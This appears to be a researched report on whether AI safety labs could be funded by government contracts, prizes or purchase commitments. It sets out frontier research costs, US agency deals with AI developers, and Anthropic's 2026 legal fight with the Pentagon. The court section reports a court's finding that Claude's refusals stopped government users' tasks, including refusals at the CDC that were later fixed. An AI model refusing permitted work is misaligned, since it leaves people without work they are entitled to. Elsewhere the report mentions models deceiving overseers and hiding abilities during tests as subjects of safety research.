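# Government contracts, prizes and advance commitments as funding for AI safety labs

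## What would a safety lab need money for, and what counts as non-product revenue?

An AI safety lab is an organisation whose stated purpose is to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Some study models built by other companies, while others train their own. The most ambitious train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pay for frontier research by selling access to their models and raising money from investors. Governments, foundations and foreign states could in principle pay instead, through research contracts, prizes, free computing time or purchase commitments. Whether that could sustain a safety lab depends first on what the lab wants to do, because the most expensive kind of safety work costs several hundred times as much as the cheapest.

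### Why do without products?

The case against products is that a company dependent on sales has an incentive to release a model before its rivals do. It also has an incentive to move engineers from safety research, which few customers pay for directly, to features that customers ask for.

OpenAI's turn to advertising is a mild example of how a need for income can override a stated preference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort", but the company began showing advertisements in February 2026, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Advertising is not a safety failure, but Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, reports a case closer to safety. Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in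 the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion. Some of those breaches may have been purely commercial, but Anthropic gives up income whenever it enforces its rules against a paying customer, a choice that a lab with no customers would not face.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This is weaker than a duty to put safety first. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. All of this is evidence about incentives. A documented case of a company releasing a model too early because it needed the sales would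 be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see one.

The reply is that a lab without products may fall behind and lose influence. Anthropic makes a version of this argument to its investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, its business plan centres on AI that improves AI, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, and it will not slow down alone. A safety lab two years behind the frontier might be studying dangers that have changed in the newest models, and governments and competitors would have less reason to listen to it. Sales also help a lab to borrow, since a lab without them would probably have little to promise lenders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, finds that institutional investors seem willing to lend against Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, at least when established suppliers take on part of the risk.

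Much of this disagreement is about whether useful safety research needs the newest models and, if so, whether the lab has to train them itself.

### Three kinds of work and their price

Safety research on other people's models is the cheapest option. Researchers test whether a model deceives its users, examine its internal workings, or check whether a monitoring method detects its misbehavior. They need salaries, some compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models) and permission to use the model. If pay, offices and compute come to $500,000 per person per year, a lab of 100 people costs $50 million a year.

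A lab that trains research models below the frontier needs more, because it must run its own experiments. The accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026 give a rough idea of the cost. By Epoch AI's tabulation, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in six months. At those rates, a full year would cost about $250 million for MiniMax and $510 million for Z.ai, excluding the compute used to serve customers. A safety lab might pay more for equally good models, because it might not want to train them on the outputs of another company's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted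 more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

Training frontier models is a very different expense, and working out what it would cost a lab with no customers takes some arithmetic.

### A yardstick for the frontier

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from July to September 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, for an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $20.9 billion. That figure excludes stock pay, which was another $2.6 billion according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Sales therefore covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs and a little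 under half of OpenAI's.

These totals include a great deal of spending that a lab without customers wouldn't need, such as the compute used to answer customers' requests and the commission paid to cloud companies that sell the lab's models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and books the cloud companies' share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the two companies' revenues are not quite comparable.

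Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If research took about two thirds of the third-quarter bill as well, it used $6.6 billion, or about $26 billion a year. Research staff might add $1 billion a quarter. That figure is a guess, but a reasonable one given Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on its entire staff and other costs in 2025. The total would then be about $30 billion a year.

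The two-thirds assumption could be wrong in either direction. Sales grew by 47% between the second quarter and the third, so customers may have used a larger share of the machines. The third quarter was also expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). A sensible floor for the year is $20 billion, which assumes that research took only half of the compute and that staff cost nothing.

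The split in OpenAI's spending is harder to guess, but Anthropic's can serve as a model. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% on research compute, 28% on serving customers, and 30% on staff and everything else. Research compute and some of the staff costs make up roughly half. Half of OpenAI's third-quarter spending, annualized, is about $42 billion. The same calculation for Anthropic's third quarter, excluding the donation charge, gives $31 billion, close to the figure from the compute accounts.

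A frontier lab without customers needs about $30 billion a year at late-2026 prices, with a plausible range of $20 billion to $40 billion. This figure will change quickly, probably upwards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic has contracts, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, that require it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Two thirds of that is $47 billion, which is above the top of the range.

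A lab would need money for much more than a single training run. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute that went into the final training runs for released models, and found 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A lab that followed the leaders might skip some experiments, since it would already know which ideas work. Denain and Wu looked for that saving and found it possible at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, though three companies are too few to settle the question.

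Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At the third-quarter spending rate, 6% is around $1.6 billion a year. An outside lab could match Anthropic's safety compute for about a twentieth of the $30 billion it costs to stay at the frontier, if someone with a frontier model gave it access. A safety lab that trained its own frontier models and divided its compute as Anthropic does would spend most of its funders' money on making models more capable.

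### Which income counts

Non-product revenue is income that a lab earns without selling access to its models. Whether income qualifies depends on what the lab provides, not on who pays. If a ministry buys chatbot licences for its staff, that is an ordinary sale, just as it would be to a bank. The lab must keep the service running, answer complaints and worry about renewal.

| Form of money | What the payer gets | When the lab gets paid | Non-product revenue? |
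|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | Specified research or a prototype | During the work | Yes |
| Grant | Work on an agreed topic, on looser terms | Before or during the work | Yes |
| Inducement prize | A goal that the funder announced in advance | After success | Yes |
| Government purchase of an ordinary product | Use of a model | On delivery or with use | No |
| Advance market commitment | A product that meets a set standard | Once the product exists | Depends on the product |
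| Equity investment | A share of the company | Before the work | No, because it is not revenue |

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set standard. If the product is access to a safer model, the income is product revenue, although the commitment may change what the lab chooses to build. If the product is a tool for testing or monitoring other companies' models, the lab can earn the money without selling a model. Some government contracts are also mixed, because they are presented as research but include a large amount of model access.

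Anthropic has almost no non-product revenue by this definition. According to Sacra, it earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with $26.3 billion coming from customers who paid by use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Any revenue from research contracts was too small to show in these rounded figures.

Economists who study how to pay for innovation also sort funding by its timing. Push funding, such as grants and research contracts, pays for work before results exist. Pull funding, such as prizes and advance market commitments, is promised in advance but paid only once the results exist. The funder bears the risk of failure under push funding, because researchers are paid even if the work fails. Under pull funding, the lab bears that risk, and even if it succeeds it must cover its costs until the payment arrives. A frontier lab that worked for three years towards a prize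 would need about $90 billion from other sources in the meantime.

### Safe Superintelligence, a lab on equity alone

Safe Superintelligence already tries to do frontier research without products. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, with the single aim of building an AI that is both safe and far more capable than people. Sutskever planned to release no products along the way, to avoid short-term commercial pressure, as the Chinese journalist 余 explains in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026).

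Investors have paid for all of Safe Superintelligence's work. By July 2026 the company had raised $7 billion, had no revenue and had no plan to sell anything soon, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. That month Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took a substantial stake in the company. Safe Superintelligence expects the investment to let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion.

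That would bring the total to $12 billion in about two years, a remarkable sum for a company with nothing to sell. It would cover decades of work at a lab that trains models below the frontier, but less than five months at a frontier lab that spends $30 billion a year.

The company's refusal to sell may also be ending. In late August 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that the company could soon unveil a product. An article in the paper's Hebrew edition, גלעד's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026), said the product was meant to overcome the limited memory of current models and let them adapt to each user in real time. That sounds like a consumer product. Equity investors expect a return, so a lab that takes their money has probably only postponed the pressure to sell.

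### Dependence and mission drift

Nvidia's deal with Safe Superintelligence also illustrates dependence, a lab's exposure to harm if one funder withdraws or changes its terms. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, but its planned growth now depends on Nvidia as both investor and supplier. Nvidia also got a rare look at the company's secret research, either as a condition of the deal or as a courtesy. A lab funded entirely by one ministry's research contract would depend on a single customer for all its revenue. Companies with products have some dependence too, but they can spread it across many customers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25%.

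Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation works on, away from its stated purpose and towards what brings in money. For example, a lab founded to study whether models deceive the people overseeing them might accept an agency's contract to test how well models break into computer networks. The work is useful and pays for ten salaries, so the lab hires ten security specialists. When the contract ends, it looks for a similar one to keep them employed, without any threat from the agency. A lab can drift even if it depends little on any one funder, for instance if it has twenty small contracts, none of them for the research it was founded to do. A lab with one patient, undemanding funder may instead keep to its purpose for years, then close within months of that funder's departure.

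## How much have US agencies paid frontier developers since 2024?

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with four frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, but public records show that the department had committed only about $2 million to each. Agencies also buy from these developers through other companies, and Anthropic expected its public-sector sales to pass $500 million a year in 2026. Nearly all of this money pays for using models, so very little would count as non-product revenue.

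### From a ban to classified networks

OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in 2024. Google reversed a similar rule in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

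US agencies got Claude mostly through other companies. Claude spread through the Defense Department because Anthropic agreed to integrate it with software from Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). From March 2025, the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partners' platforms. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. A small safety lab seeking classified contracts might have to pay its staff through a similar wait.

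Sales through partners also obscure how much developers receive. When an agency pays Palantir for software that runs on Claude, the federal record lists the payment to Palantir but not Anthropic's share, which is private between the two companies.

### Ceilings of $200 million, obligations of $2 million

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with the other three companies in July. The office said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself (CDAO, 2025).

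Each deal is an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that agencies often use for prototypes and that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes it as a flexible but legally binding way to fund new technology. It suits companies that have never worked for the military. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, lists it as exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, so OpenAI can skip much of the bookkeeping that traditional defence contractors do. The four agreements each pay a fixed amount, so the company absorbs any overrun. A cost-plus contract would instead repay the company's allowed costs and add a fee.

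The $200 million is a contract ceiling, the most the department may spend. The first obligations, or money it legally committed to pay, were much smaller. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is evidently the company through which xAI signed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported just under $2 million for OpenAI. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the department would spend that much only if it exercised every option, which was not guaranteed (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*).

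The Pentagon does not seem to have added money to OpenAI's agreement by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's record dates from March 31, a month after the company signed an amendment to put its models on classified networks. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their HigherGov records, *HQ08832590014*, *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590015*, also show $2.0 million each, but they date from August 2025 and would not include any later payment. The Pentagon may also have paid for classified work under separate contracts.

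Outsiders have trouble tracking this kind of spending. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that "other transaction" agreements do not have to appear on USAspending, the government's public spending site. Profiles drawn from federal award data can therefore be very incomplete. Sweetspot's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, for example, lists only one award to Anthropic, $18,960 from the State Department.

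Poulson also pointed to a $3.5 million agreement for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov lists the whole sum as obligated, which is more than the obligations recorded for OpenAI's better-known agreement. Together, the five agreements account for about $11.5 million in recorded obligations, which is a minimum but far below $800 million.

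### What the Pentagon bought

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported on them in September 2026. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, but they show that all four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence and combat.

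The rest of the package was closer to consulting. The companies promised to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and to comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also agreed to tabletop exercises, in which engineers and officials play through an imagined situation. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use the technology. In return, the companies could receive military test data and briefings on operations and threats, which would help them fit their models to the military's needs.

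The work closest to safety research is what the contracts call risk forecasting and threat ideation, in which the labs were to predict the dangers of coming models so that the department could prepare for them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. In her view, the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. That is a fair objection to relying on the forecasts alone, but people who have worked with unreleased models may still know things that would help an outside assessor.

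The forecasts are also weak as a source of research funding, because they mostly pay a lab to pass on what it already knows. A safety research contract would pay for new experiments, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities during a test. Anthropic's part of the programme may have come closer to funding such work. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'* reported that Anthropic's prototypes would focus on reliability, resistance to attack and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI described its pilot in terms of military health care, procurement data and cyber defence.

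Outsiders can't determine what percentage of the work concerned safety, partly because the department added deliverables later and the government redacted their descriptions. At $500,000 per researcher per year, $2 million would employ two researchers for two years. If all four companies had spent every recorded dollar on safety, the money would have employed at most eight.

Two of the papers, however, indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

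The prototypes seem to have worked mainly as a way into larger, ordinary product sales. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced procurement contracts with seven technology companies, including OpenAI and Google (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*). Anthropic was absent after refusing to drop two limits on military use. In August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

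### Civilian agencies paid a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, made its own AI deals under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within a week it added Claude at the same price for all three branches of government. According to GSA, Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. xAI charged $0.42 for Grok, a price GSA advertised as the lowest yet.

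These were effectively free samples, and some came with limits. The $1 Claude offer covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, which are smaller than Anthropic's best, and ended on August 10, 2026, according to the reseller Carahsoft. The labs still had to pay for the computing, so they were in effect subsidizing the government.

The size of the subsidy is uncertain. GSA counts about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements. If that is the difference between normal prices and what agencies paid, it overstates what the labs gave up, because few agencies would have bought as much at full price. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI's licence fee is $15 per user per month and that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT. A year of those fees for a million users would have come to about $180 million, a narrower estimate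 that covers only ChatGPT.

Anthropic has also worked for the government without charge. In April 2026 it announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It said in the court record that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have now moved to charging for use. They bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. GSA's *Buy SI*, the agency's price list, gave these terms in late November 2026:

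| Company | Price in 2025–26 | Present terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per organisation | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Anthropic has regained its place on the list. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), GSA terminated the company's OneGov contract after President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology.

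Token sales probably make money even at these discounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers and took in about $16 billion, so a price 40% lower should still cover the cost of that compute. Sales could also grow, since OpenAI says its new terms are open to about 23 million public employees, including those of state and local governments. But OpenAI's agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, so it is hard for a lab to plan research around the income.

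### Anthropic's estimate of $500 million

The best figure for what public customers together might pay a frontier lab comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Anthropic executives told the court in March 2026 what the company stood to lose from the government's ban, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026. Ramasamy also expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in recurring revenue tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

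Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions and regular usage at a given moment, so the company receives that amount only if customers stay. Anthropic also had a reason to choose high estimates, since it wanted to show the court a serious injury. However, the statements were sworn, and public-sector recurring revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026.

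The $150 million far exceeds the recorded obligation of $2 million, presumably because much of the money reaches Anthropic through Palantir, cloud companies and defence contractors. Some of it also depended on contracts that the company had not yet signed.

For Anthropic, $500 million a year is only about 1% of total revenue, so the company could lose its public customers and survive.

### Where the rest of the federal money goes

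The government spends heavily on AI, but mostly on companies other than frontier developers. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) summarises for IBM the same researchers' Brookings Institution study of federal AI contracts, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). It puts obligations at $675 million in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the 2026 figure. These numbers need some caution, because the growth rate given for Defense implies that its 2024 contracts were worth more than the whole government's.

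Federal AI contracts normally have ceilings far above the amount obligated. Across all such contracts in 2026, obligations came to about 8% of potential value. The prototype agreements with the four labs are an extreme case, at 1%.

Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as examples of the established firms that dominate total contract value. None of them is a frontier lab. These firms mostly advise agencies or build and run systems for them. When they use a frontier model, they pay its developer as a supplier. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what a lab could earn directly, and a worse one to what it could earn for research.

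### The sums in days of spending

Anthropic spent about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A research-only frontier lab with a budget of $30 billion a year would spend about $82 million a day. The table shows how long each source of money would last at those rates.

| Source of money | Amount per year | At Anthropic's total spending | At a research-only frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
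| Recorded obligation under one prototype agreement | $1 million | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Full ceiling of one prototype agreement | $100 million | 13 hours | 29 hours |
| All four ceilings, paid to one lab | $400 million | 2.1 days | 4.9 days |
| Anthropic's public-sector estimate | $500 million | 2.6 days | 6.1 days |
| All federal AI obligations in 2026 | $7.2 billion | 38 days | 88 days |

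A $200 million ceiling over two years is $100 million a year, which covers about half a day of Anthropic's spending. Even at the low end of the estimated cost of research alone, the full ceiling would fund less than two days of frontier research. The $500 million row also overstates the available funding, because it counts revenue before subtracting the cost of serving the customers who pay it. If the government redirected all of its AI obligations to one frontier lab, the money would last less than three months.

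If a 100-person lab that studies other companies' models costs $50 million a year, one full $200 million ceiling would fund two such labs for the whole two years. The $2 million that the Pentagon actually recorded would fund one for about two weeks.

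## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Within a week President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic has since won one court case and lost another, and its quarterly revenue has more than tripled. It could afford to refuse partly because so little of its income came from government customers. A safety lab funded by government contracts would find a similar refusal harder to afford.

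### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic's terms for military use were already looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

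In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. On surveillance, Anthropic objected partly because it thought AI made possible kinds of monitoring that legislators had never considered, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out enough.

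Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

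Amodei refused in public on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered cloud companies and other customers whose dealings with Anthropic were unrelated to defence.

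Civilian agencies responded quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude off the department's systems within 180 days.

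### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The laws define supply chain risk differently, but both let him exclude a supplier if he finds in writing that doing so is necessary to reduce that risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on attacks through defence suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
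| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can review these exclusions |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and in August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new version before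 use.

The government fell back on arguing that it could no longer trust the company. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting.

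The government's conduct hurt its case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before calling it a danger. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, and in April officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

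Katsas argued mainly that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. On his reading, anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function can create a supply chain risk, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off switch did not help the company, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one.

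Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas also said that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

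This evidence looks weaker beside the California record. The government's briefs there relied on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. Lin had read a government filing as a concession that the Pentagon would have acted even if Anthropic had accepted the term. If she read it correctly, the refusal cannot fully explain the Pentagon's action. The majority also thought any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later saw the Pentagon's reasons, answered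 them and lost again in June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that the word covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. A company that openly states its limits in a contract is being neither subversive nor deceptive. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

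The text fits the majority's reading better, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But that reading is very broad. Developers commonly train models to refuse some requests, so the government could apply the same reasoning to almost any developer. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record points to a narrower set of threats.

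On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's article appeared. For now the Pentagon's exclusion stands, but civilian agencies can buy Claude again.

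### The case for the Pentagon

An army that buys trucks does not let the manufacturer decide where to drive them. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they cannot remove Amodei. The appeals court majority made a similar point, writing that the president and the defense secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

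As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Katsas took the same worry seriously, writing of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

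The surveillance limit is also harder for a supplier to defend than the weapons limit. A developer knows better than its customer whether a model is reliable enough to select targets. But legislators should decide whether surveillance law is out of date, and Anthropic has no special authority on that question.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the two sides were mostly fighting over who had the final say.

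All of this justifies the Pentagon buying from another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for ordering unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and her March injunction did not require it to use Claude.

### What rivals signed

Hours after the ban, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon that allowed its models onto classified networks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei used the phrase "safety theater" to dismiss the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight.

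The seven companies that won Pentagon procurement contracts in May, including OpenAI and Google, presumably accepted "any lawful use" as well, since Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services. A company can accept that term and still train its model to refuse certain requests, because the term limits only what the contract may forbid.

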